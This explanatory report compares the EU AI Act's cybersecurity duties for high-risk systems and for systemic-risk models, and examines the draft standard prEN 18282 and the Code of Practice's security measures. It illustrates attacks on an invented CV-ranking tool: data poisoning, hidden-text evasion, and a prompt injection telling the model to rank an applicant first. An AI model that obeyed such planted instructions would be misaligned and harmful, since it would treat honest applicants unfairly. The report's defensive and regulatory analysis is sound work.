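# Can the EU's draft AI cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems serve for general-purpose models with systemic risk?

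## What are the two cybersecurity duties, and where does the standard come from?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act places one cybersecurity duty on companies that provide certain AI products, which it calls high-risk AI systems, and a separate one on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, are drafting a standard for the first duty. The second duty has no such standard, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has not yet requested one.

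### Systems, models and systemic risk

An AI system is a working product that takes inputs and infers from them how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model is the component of that product that has learned from data. For example, a bank's tool for scoring loan applicants is a system that contains a model, a database, a user interface and connections to the bank's other software.

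Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the fields in Annex III of the Act. Annex I adds AI that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device, a toy or a lift. Providers of all these systems must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which range from risk management to cybersecurity.

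A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into many different systems. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by European Parliament Research last updated on 21 October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. It also records that the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and that the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The two cybersecurity duties therefore sit in different chapters and come from different stages of drafting, which partly explains why they match so poorly.

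Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetical steps. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, have serious effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through the many products that contain the model.

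A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own systemic-risk model owes both duties, one for the tool and the other for the model. A company that builds the same tool on a model licensed from someone else normally owes only the duty for the tool.

### How the two texts differ

Article 15(5), the longer provision, states the aim that high-risk systems resist outside interference, sets the level of protection, and lists the kinds of attack that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Article 55(1)(d) is a single clause with no list of attacks. Most of its detail comes from recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Recital 76 serves this purpose for Article 15(5).

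| | Article 15(5) and recital 76 | Article 55(1)(d) and recital 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of protection | The high-risk AI system; in the recital also, "as appropriate", the underlying ICT infrastructure | The systemic-risk model "and the physical infrastructure of the model" |
| Level of protection | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |
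| Events to guard against | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's "use, outputs or performance" | In the recital: accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access, model theft |
| Attacks or assets named | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | In the recital: model weights, algorithms, servers, data sets |

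The two duties require different levels of protection because the risks behind them differ. For a high-risk system, the risk is harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of the people whom one product affects. For a systemic-risk model, it is harm on the scale of a society, and protection that suits a loan-scoring tool could be far too weak. The Act's use of "appropriate" for high-risk systems and "adequate" for systemic-risk models probably means little by itself. "Adequate" suggests a fixed minimum, while Article 15(5) ties "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks. But the Act defines neither word, and recital 115, on systemic-risk models, describes suitable controls as "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which is almost exactly the formula of Article 15(5).

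The two duties differ more clearly in what they protect. Article 15(5) concerns a product in its setting, while Article 55(1)(d) concerns the model itself, whether or not it is running inside a product, and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Recital 115 mentions servers, operational security and "cyber and physical access controls". These belong largely to conventional cybersecurity, which protects networks, machines, accounts and premises and is not specific to AI. Recital 76 also covers the infrastructure under a high-risk system, but only "as appropriate", and Article 15(5) does not mention it.

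The two duties also differ in what counts as a security failure. The opening sentence of Article 15(5) concerns attempts to alter how a system behaves. Stealing a copy of a model's weights, the learned numerical values that make the model work, alters nothing, and the system goes on giving the same answers as before. Recital 115 explicitly mentions theft and leakage. Article 15(5) does include "confidentiality attacks" in its list, and recital 76 mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security properties" and gives the example of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. But in Article 15(5), confidentiality is one item in a list whose stated purpose is resilience against alteration.

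The two texts also differ in whose actions they cover. Article 15(5) is about "unauthorised third parties". The other text includes accidental leakage, which needs no attacker, and unauthorised release. An employee could be responsible for such a release, and an employee is not obviously a third party.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

Neither provision gives technical detail. This is normal in EU product law, where the legislator sets the required outcome and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support a particular law. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes this as a division of labour, in which technical experts supply the state-of-the-art methods that the Act only refers to. Following such a standard is voluntary, so a provider may instead work out its own reading of the law.

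The incentive to follow the standard is the presumption of conformity. If a product complies with a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity.

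Pouget and colleagues describe six steps that a standard must pass through before it gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission first issues a request that identifies the legal provisions and sets a delivery date. A working group of experts from the national standards bodies, who are not paid by CEN and CENELEC, then writes a draft. In the enquiry, the national bodies comment and vote on the complete draft. The working group revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. Finally, the Commission assesses whether the published text matches both the request and the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only from then on.

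Very negative comments at the enquiry can send a draft back for a large rewrite and a second enquiry. A working group may also drop contested material to get the rest through, which leaves a standard that covers less than the Commission requested. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex that maps its clauses to the provisions of the law and lists any requirements the standard does not cover.

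### The path of prEN 18282

The standard is prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems"; "pr" marks a draft. It comes from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write AI standards. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the Act's text was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 2 October 2024 as the start date for the cybersecurity standard and lists it under JTC 21's Working Group 5. That left only seven months before the deadline, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

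The request now in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871. It repealed the 2023 request and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, about two months later. The title now refers to "high-risk AI-systems" instead of "Union policy on artificial intelligence", but the Commission says the scope of the requested standards stayed the same. Cybersecurity is the eighth of the ten subjects the request lists. The cybersecurity standard must comprehensively cover all elements of Article 15(5) and take due account of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. The request does not mention Article 55. The decision expires on 28 February 2027.

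The August deadline passed as well. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at its enquiry, it would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. Some members of the committee objected, and CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note, reports their warning that a smaller circle and fewer steps would undermine consensus. The note describes the fast-tracked drafts as dealing with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so the cybersecurity draft may not have been among the six. Where the rule about comments applies, even a well-founded request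 to widen a draft at the enquiry stage would not change the first edition.

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry that includes the draft's opening pages. In those pages, the scope clause reproduces the list of attacks in Article 15(5) of the AI Act nearly word for word, and the definition of cybersecurity comes from recital 76. National bodies collected comments on their own timetables. The Serbian listing, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the closing stage on 6 July, while DIN took comments in Germany until 15 July.

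There appears to be no public report of the vote's result. On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one finished standard under the Act and described the rest as still in development. An undated list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes prEN 18282 among the unfinished standards. The draft therefore seems to have been still unpublished at the start of December 2026, and the Commission can cite a standard only after it is published. iTeh Standards gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, which JTC 21 could easily miss, given its record.

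The only finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gives some idea of the pace. Its enquiry opened in the autumn of 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). On 19 October the Commission announced its citation (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*), which was the first under the AI Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Adoption took eight or nine months from the enquiry, and citation took another three. At the same speed, the cybersecurity standard would be adopted in January or February 2027 and cited in the spring.

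EU law defines a harmonised standard as one that a standards body adopts on the basis of a Commission request. Publication on 12 January would be less than seven weeks before this request expires. The Commission can extend the expiry date, as it did in 2025, so a delay would not necessarily prevent the standard from being harmonised. An extension or a new request would also be a chance to reconsider the scope.

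### When each duty applies

The duties on model providers took effect first, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, not tied to the publication of standards, so the duties will start whether or not prEN 18282 is ready. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems that public authorities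 use.

Article 15(5), for which a standard is being drafted, does not apply until the end of 2027. Article 55(1)(d) has been enforceable since August 2026, but the providers it covers have no harmonised standard to follow. The Commission points them to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary and carries no presumption of conformity.

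## What does the draft standard ask a provider to do?

The draft standard asks a provider to examine its AI system, work out how someone could attack it using AI-specific methods, and decide which of those attacks matter. The provider then chooses measures against them, tests the measures, and documents each step. Clauses 5 to 12 set out this process in about 26 of the draft's roughly 55 pages.

The free sample from iTeh Standards contains the whole introduction, the scope clause and the definitions up to number 3.2.35. For clauses 5 to 12 and the annexes, only the headings and page numbers are public, because the standards bodies sell the complete text (DIN charges from €149.80). The headings show which subjects a clause covers and roughly how much space each one takes, but not how demanding the requirements are. Any public account of the method therefore has to rely on the headings, introduction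 and definitions, and is partly inference.

An example invented for this report illustrates the steps. A company sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The company downloaded a pre-trained language model from another developer and trained it further on past applications and recruiters' decisions. Every three months it retrains the model on the hiring results that employers send back. The tool is a high-risk system under Annex III because it is used for recruitment.

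### From circumstances to risks

Clause 5 sets out a general framework. Its headings cover how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate to each other, what outcomes the provider must reach, and how the provider documents the framework. The practical work starts in clause 6, which covers the "relevant circumstances". Under Article 15(5), the level of protection depends on these circumstances. The draft defines circumstances as the specific, short-term conditions that affect risk in a given situation. It uses "environment" for the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors around the system.

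Clause 6 also asks the provider to identify its assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to alter, copy or disable. Annex D covers AI-specific assets in two pages and is normative, so a provider must follow it to claim compliance. The standard's definitions suggest that these assets include training data, model weights and the "configuration", which includes the standing instructions a developer gives a language model. The definitions also cover "exposure-restricted data", whose exposure to unauthorised parties would pose an unacceptable risk.

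For the CV tool, the important circumstances include that applicants are strangers who can upload any file and gain from a higher rank, and that employers' feedback is used in further training. The assets include past applications, the model, its scoring instructions and the uploaded CVs.

Under clause 7, the provider looks for AI-specific vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit. The public definitions distinguish model flaws, which lie in the model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, from operational vulnerabilities, which lie in how people set up or use the system. The CV tool might have both. If it reads text that is invisible to a human reader of the document, that is a model flaw, because it comes from how the company built the tool. If an employer's whole staff shares one account, that is an operational vulnerability, because the company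 cannot tell who sent back which hiring result.

Clause 8 turns to threats, the attacks that could exploit those weaknesses. The company might list four:

- An applicant copies keywords from the job advertisement into the CV in white text on a white background.
- A recruitment agency submits thousands of slightly different CVs to learn how the scoring works.
- Someone with access to an employer's account sends back false hiring results to skew the next round of training.
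- Someone tampered with the pre-trained model before the company downloaded it.

The draft covers vulnerabilities before threats, but clauses 7 and 8 each end with a subclause that links to the other clause. A provider can probably work from threats to vulnerabilities as well as the reverse, since a newly discovered attack often reveals an unnoticed weakness.

Clause 9 covers how to decide which risks matter, and the draft uses two definitions of risk here. The first, from the AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The second, from the Cyber Resilience Act, defines "cybersecurity risk" by combining the size of a loss or disruption with the probability of the incident that causes it. A note to the second definition, based on the information security standard EN ISO/IEC 27000, refers to "harm to an organization".

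Assessing risk to the company can give a different answer from assessing risk to the people its system affects. For example, hidden keywords in a CV do the company almost no harm but can keep honest applicants from getting an interview. A company that counted only its own losses would put this attack near the bottom of its list, while the AI Act is concerned with the applicants. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and subclause 9.3 links cybersecurity risks to the "risk control measures" for the whole AI system. The provider probably has to connect the two kinds of risk under that subclause, but its heading does not show how.

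The provider feeds its findings under the draft into its overall risk management system rather than a separate one for cybersecurity. A companion draft, prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that overall system. In the example, the company might decide that hidden keywords are likely and unfair enough to need action, and that a tampered base model is unlikely but would affect every employer at once. It might accept a small remaining risk that someone works out whether a particular person's CV was in the training data, and record its reasons.

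### A grid of attacks and measures

Clause 10, on selecting and implementing measures, is by far the longest. Its structure comes from one sentence in Article 15(5), which lists five kinds of attack or weakness and five things to do about them. The draft has a subclause for each of the 25 combinations. The Article 15(5) sentence also appears in the original proposal for the standard, which BSI, the British standards body, has published. According to the proposal, it was based on the Commission's draft request of May 2022 and the March 2024 text of the Act.

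The draft defines "detect" as identifying an attack or attempted attack, for example by monitoring the system or analysing its data. It defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time, whereas security specialists often use the word for any safeguard. The public sample ends before the definitions of "prevent", "respond" and "resolve". In their ordinary senses, preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, responding means acting once someone notices it, and resolving means repairing the damage and removing the cause.

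The row and column headings in the table below follow clause 10. The entries are examples for the CV tool and are not requirements of the draft.

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (10.1) | Accept hiring results only from verified accounts | Look for sudden changes in one account's results | Suspend retraining | Delete the false results and retrain | Cap the influence of any one account |
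| Model poisoning (10.2) | Check the origin and digital signature of the base model | Score a fixed set of CVs after every update | Withdraw the update | Rebuild from a clean version | Release updates to a few employers first |
| Evasion (10.3) | Remove invisible text from CVs | Compare the visible text with the text the tool extracts | Send suspicious CVs to a recruiter | Correct the text extraction and rescore | Never reject an applicant on the score alone |
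| Confidentiality attacks (10.4) | Show broad score bands, not exact scores | Look for many near-identical CVs | Block the account | Retrain without the exposed records | Limit the number of CVs per account |
| Model flaws (10.5) | Review the model's design before release | Test unusual layouts and languages | Switch off the affected function | Correct the flaw | Keep manual screening available |

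Article 15(5) and the draft's scope clause both include the words "where appropriate", so a provider probably does not need a measure in every cell. For instance, a tool that never retrains on customers' data has less need to guard against false hiring results.

The 25 subclauses take up about eleven pages, or less than half a page each on average. That is enough space for general requirements, but hardly enough for detailed engineering instructions for every type of model. One would expect this of a standard that, according to DIN's project page, "is not specific to any particular sector". Each subclause has to apply to both an image classifier in a medical device and a language model that reads CVs.

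Unlike the subclauses in the grid, subclause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, is not divided into five kinds of measure. In DIN's contents list it begins on the same page as clause 11, so it is less than a page long. It probably covers prompt injection, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to rank its author first. The grid also applies to generative models, but this short subclause is the part of the draft that addresses them by name, and most models with systemic risk are generative.

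### Testing and documentation

Clause 11 covers five types of test, most of which correspond to rows of the grid. Three are poisoning resistance testing, adversarial testing and confidentiality testing. The fourth, "model or algorithm exploitation testing", presumably looks for model flaws. The fifth, "composite and red-team testing", presumably combines several attacks. Red-team testers act as attackers and try to defeat the system by any means they can find.

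The CV company could test its defence against poisoning by adding a thousand false hiring results to a copy of its training data, retraining the model and measuring how far the rankings move. It could test its defence against evasion by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in their hidden text.

Adversarial testing is the only type with its own subclauses. They cover choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions matter because a tester who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to a CV will raise its score most, while a tester who can only submit CVs has to use trial and error. A tool could pass against the second tester and fail badly against the first.

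Subclause 11.2 covers "life cycle triggers", the events after which a provider has to test. Retraining the CV tool each quarter would be an obvious candidate, because a test from January shows little about a model that has since been retrained on new data.

According to the scope clause, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. Subclause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, is the likely place for them, but at a fraction of a page it is too short to list pass marks for every attack and every kind of system. It probably requires each provider to set and justify its own. The CV company might decide that hidden text may not move an applicant by more than two places in a list of one hundred, while another company might allow ten. Both criteria are objective, in that anyone can check whether a tool meets them. But if this reading is right, two products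 could comply with the same standard and offer very different levels of protection.

Under Clause 12, the provider then documents the results of the earlier steps, from circumstances to testing. The clause also covers the instructions for use, where the provider can tell customers about conditions that only they can meet. For example, the CV company could tell employers to give each recruiter a separate account and to have a person review rejections.

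### The limits the draft sets itself

The draft's most important limit is that it does not cover conventional cybersecurity requirements for the infrastructure under an AI system. According to the introduction in iTeh Standards' sample, these requirements "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". The introduction refers to other standards and established practice for them.

Article 15(5) is meant to prevent intruders from altering a system's outputs, for example by logging in to the CV tool with a stolen administrator's password and rearranging the rankings. But the draft leaves passwords, access rights and server software to conventional cybersecurity, so a company could follow it in full and still be open to this attack.

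The boundary between AI-specific and conventional cybersecurity is also hard to draw, because the draft defines conventional cybersecurity only as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. Some of the attacks it defines are close to conventional ones. A "model deserialization attack" hides malicious code in a model so that the code runs when someone loads the file, much like an ordinary software attack. "Model input theft" covers any unauthorised access to a model's input. For the CV tool, that input is the CVs, which a thief could most easily copy from a database by conventional means. The definition seems to include that theft, even though most of the defences against it are outside the draft's scope.

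The draft also has no normative references, which would make parts of other standards compulsory. It cites several standards, including ISO/IEC 27000, as sources of definitions, and an informative annex covers related standards, but none of these becomes a requirement. The draft is therefore self-contained, but it does not import conventional security requirements from an established information security standard, as it could have done.

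General organisational controls are similarly optional. Annex B recommends an AI management system, good software engineering practice and the inclusion of AI in the company's information security management. The one-page annex is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still comply. Clause 10 may still require some organisational steps against particular attacks, because the draft defines a "measure" as a technical or organisational action. But the draft does not appear to require a company-wide security programme.

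Four principles in the introduction govern how providers should apply the draft. Principle 3 gives them the most freedom. Because AI security techniques are not equally mature for every type of system, it allows a provider to use alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable". The provider must justify the choice in its technical documentation.

There is a good case for such a rule, because researchers have no reliable defences against some of the attacks in the grid, and providers could not meet a standard that demanded them. Its weakness is that the provider makes the judgement. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the AI Act lets providers assess their own conformity, so no outside body has to accept the justification before the product goes on sale. An authority might examine it only later, perhaps after an incident.

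Principle 4 adds that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack and that the aim is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation". Principle 2 says the draft complements conventional cybersecurity and the other duties for AI systems, such as data governance and human oversight. Principle 1 allows the draft to be used for AI systems that are not high-risk, but refers only to systems, not to models on their own. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar*, a notice for a May 2026 webinar, similarly describes the intended users as mainly providers and deployers of AI systems, "especially high risk AI systems".

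### What covers conventional cybersecurity for high-risk systems?

For many high-risk systems, another law covers much of what the draft leaves out. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements". CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* summarises these as any software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions", the remote computing the product needs to work. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the duties for Annex III systems begin.

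Article 12 connects this law to the AI Act. It concerns products that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and are also high-risk AI systems. As Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, an online copy of the provisions, shows, such products "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if they meet three conditions:

- The product fulfils the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I.
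- The manufacturer's processes comply with Part II of that annex, which is about handling vulnerabilities.
- The manufacturer demonstrates, in the product's EU declaration of conformity, that it has achieved the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition keeps manufacturers from using Article 12 to get around the AI Act. Ordinary product security does not stop data poisoning, and a manufacturer that had done nothing about AI-specific attacks could hardly claim to have reached the level of Article 15. The draft standard would be a natural tool for demonstrating protection against such attacks. A manufacturer could follow the draft for the five kinds of attack in clause 10 and the Cyber Resilience Act for access control, updates and vulnerabilities. This division probably explains why the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, since the Commission's request told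 CEN and CENELEC to take the Cyber Resilience Act into account. Article 12 does not affect the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

Whether the arrangement works depends on how the provider delivers its system. If employers install the CV tool on their own computers, it is a software product, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the stolen-password attack. But many companies would offer such a tool as a website. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, the Act applies to software that the manufacturer supplies to the user and generally does not apply to software that runs remotely. If the Act does not apply to the website, the provider could not rely on Article 12.

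Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act points to Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS 2) for cloud services, including software that customers use online. NIS 2 requires organisations to manage the security of their own networks and information systems. The recital describes it as covering cloud providers that are at least medium-sized, so a small start-up with a web-based CV tool could fall outside both laws. Article 15(5) of the AI Act would still apply to the start-up, but neither the draft standard nor the Cyber Resilience Act would give it conventional security requirements. A larger company would have duties under NIS 2, but meeting them would not by itself count as meeting Article 15, because NIS 2 has no counterpart to Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

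### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach a model?

Whether the same law would fill the same gap for a general-purpose model also depends on how the model reaches its users.

A model that a developer licenses for a fee and delivers as a download can be a product before anyone builds it into an application. The Act's definition of a product, which Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* prints alongside the article, includes software components that a company places on the market separately. Guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin, another law firm, also confirms that standalone software can be covered.

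Model weights may not count as software. The Act defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers. Recital 17 also mentions "software and data" as if they were different things. Developers usually deliver weights with the code that loads and runs them, and that package looks like a software product. A file containing only weights is harder to classify.

Many developers publish their model weights for free. The Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under recital 18, a free and open-source component meant for use in other manufacturers' products counts as being on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it. A general-purpose model fits the description of a component well, so a university that publishes one without earning anything from it would normally not have a manufacturer's duties.

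A company that gives its weights away could be in a different position. Under Recital 15, an intention to monetise is a sign of commercial activity, for instance where a manufacturer offers a software platform through which it earns money from other services. A free model that draws customers to the company's paid hosting might meet that description. To be treated as open-source, software must also have openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Some developers publish weights under licences that restrict their use, and those releases may not qualify.

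If users can reach the model only through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, the model is remote software, which is normally outside the Act. The exception is remote data processing. Under recital 11, this means processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, using software designed by the product's manufacturer or on its behalf. The recital gives the example of a mobile app that needs an interface or database from a service that the app's manufacturer developed.

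A chatbot app on a phone is a close match if the company that makes the app also runs the model. The hosted model would then come under the Act as part of the app. If an unrelated company builds an app that sends questions to the same model, recital 12 suggests that the model is outside the Act for that app, because the recital excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer.

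Even where the Act covers a hosted model, it covers remote processing and storage only so far as the product needs them to function. Under recital 11, the requirements also do not include measures to manage risks to the manufacturer's "network and information systems as a whole". A phone app probably does not need the computers on which the model's developer trains its next model, or the storage where it keeps spare copies of the weights. Yet recital 115 of the AI Act lists servers and weights among the things a provider of a systemic-risk model should protect.

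The Commission could still clarify some of this. Its guidance of 27 July 2026 is final but not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a consultancy's summary, mentions possible further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act interacts with the AI Act.

Guidance cannot change the wording of Article 12, however, which applies only to high-risk AI systems and only to the requirements of Article 15. A developer whose downloadable model meets every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act therefore cannot use Article 12 to show that it meets its duty under Article 55(1)(d). It may have done much useful security work, but it would have to show separately that this work provides adequate protection for a systemic-risk model.

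## What must a systemic-risk model provider protect, against whom and how well?

The fullest guidance on what counts as "adequate" protection for a systemic-risk model is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as independent experts. It sets out ten commitments for providers that sign the Code, and Commitment 6 covers security.

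The Code of Practice starts from the wording of Article 55(1)(d) and commits signatories to giving their models and the models' physical infrastructure an adequate level of protection over the whole life of the model. It adds that this protection must keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable".

Under Commitment 4, the provider defines in advance which risks are acceptable, normally by setting tiers of measurable capability, and adds a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, it must deal with them before it continues developing, selling or using the model. Weak security can therefore delay a release, at least in principle. For example, a company might rely on filters to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but those filters would not stop a thief who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere.

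### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security is meant to withstand. The goal must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities, and it must include two kinds of attacker that the glossary defines.

"Non-state external threats" are groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. A well-organised criminal gang would fit this description.

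"Insider threats" are hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems that have access to sensitive resources. Examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The definition also covers accidental leaks of a model, even if nobody involved is hostile.

The Security Goal must also include "other expected threat actors". Foreign intelligence services are the obvious candidates, but the Code doesn't name or define them, so each provider decides whether to expect them. A provider must include the two defined kinds of attacker, because the glossary treats any list after the word "including" as a minimum. It could stop at those two if it expects nobody stronger, but the developer of one of the world's most capable models would find that hard to defend.

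Measure 6.2 requires the provider to meet the goal it has set, using the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code and any other appropriate measures. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance if its computers are set up differently. It may also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

The provider has to explain these choices in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the Security Goal, the measures, how the measures meet the goal, and why any replacement measure is as good as the one it replaces.

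### What Appendix 4 contains

Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives in five groups, with at least one measure for each. Suppose a company has just trained a model, plans to sell access to it online, and keeps the weights in two data centres.

The first group is general security. Employees log in with strong passwords and a second proof of identity, and visitors use a separate network. The email system filters suspicious attachments, a policy governs USB sticks, and the company installs software updates regularly. The group also includes "zero trust architecture", in which the network checks each request instead of trusting everyone inside it. These measures aren't specific to AI, but a thief who wants a model's weights might well start with an engineer's email account.

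The second group protects the stored weights of the company's unpublished models. The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, and its systems raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and transit, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only into memory that does not retain them. Where appropriate, it uses confidential computing, which runs the model in a part of the hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. Only staff who need access may enter the data centres, and the company regularly inspects them for unauthorised people and devices.

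Some programs and people must have access to the weights for the model to run, and the third group covers them. The company authorises each one individually and checks the list at least every six months. Its security team or automated tools examine the software that accesses the weights, and few people have access without technical restrictions.

The company can also limit how fast data leaves through these interfaces. RAND, a US research organisation, puts the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes (*Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). Copying them at a limited rate takes a long time, so the company is more likely to notice.

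The fourth group covers insider threats. The company runs background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights, and trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It runs models inside sandboxes, closed environments that separate a model from the company's other systems, and checks training data for signs of tampering.

The fifth group of measures tests whether the others work. It includes frequent red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, periodic tests of employees' integrity, and a security team that responds to alerts. It also includes independent external reviews, but the objective behind them applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that considers its own experts good enough could probably do without them.

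Very little in Appendix 4 is specific to AI. The main exceptions are the sandboxes, the checks on training data and some of the restrictions on interfaces. Nearly everything else would suit any company with one extremely valuable file, and is conventional cybersecurity, which prEN 18282 leaves out.

### When Commitment 6 does not apply

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

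The Code does not explain how to compare two models. One model may be worse at most tasks but better at chemistry, and a thief might want it for that reason. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. On that reading, a model that was ahead in any dangerous capability would not be exempt.

The exemption also depends on what other companies do. If a competitor publishes a very capable model, every weaker model becomes exempt that day. The AI Act contains no such exemption, however, so the provider of an exempt model still has its duty under Article 55(1)(d). It may need to do much less to meet that duty, but it can't use the Code to show how much is enough.

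The second limit is that signatories apply the measures only until the weights are made public for download or securely deleted. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is publicly available. The Code does not specify who has to make the weights public, so, read literally, a leak would also end the commitment for that model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Ending the commitment after such a leak would make sense for secrecy, since the weights would no longer be secret.

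Both limits make less sense for tampering. Someone could still sabotage a model that is weaker than a free one or, after a provider publishes the weights, alter the copy it runs for its own customers. Commitment 6 includes a measure against sabotage, but that measure stops applying along with the rest. The duty for high-risk systems has neither limit. A recruitment tool built on a freely downloadable model needs protection for as long as its ranking of applicants matters.

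### What became of RAND's security level 3

An earlier version of the Code, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), referred to a numbered security level from the RAND report when describing outside attackers.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and estimated how feasible it was for each category to gain access to a model's weights in each of 38 ways. They then defined five security levels, one for the protection needed against each category. A measure against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out that attack.

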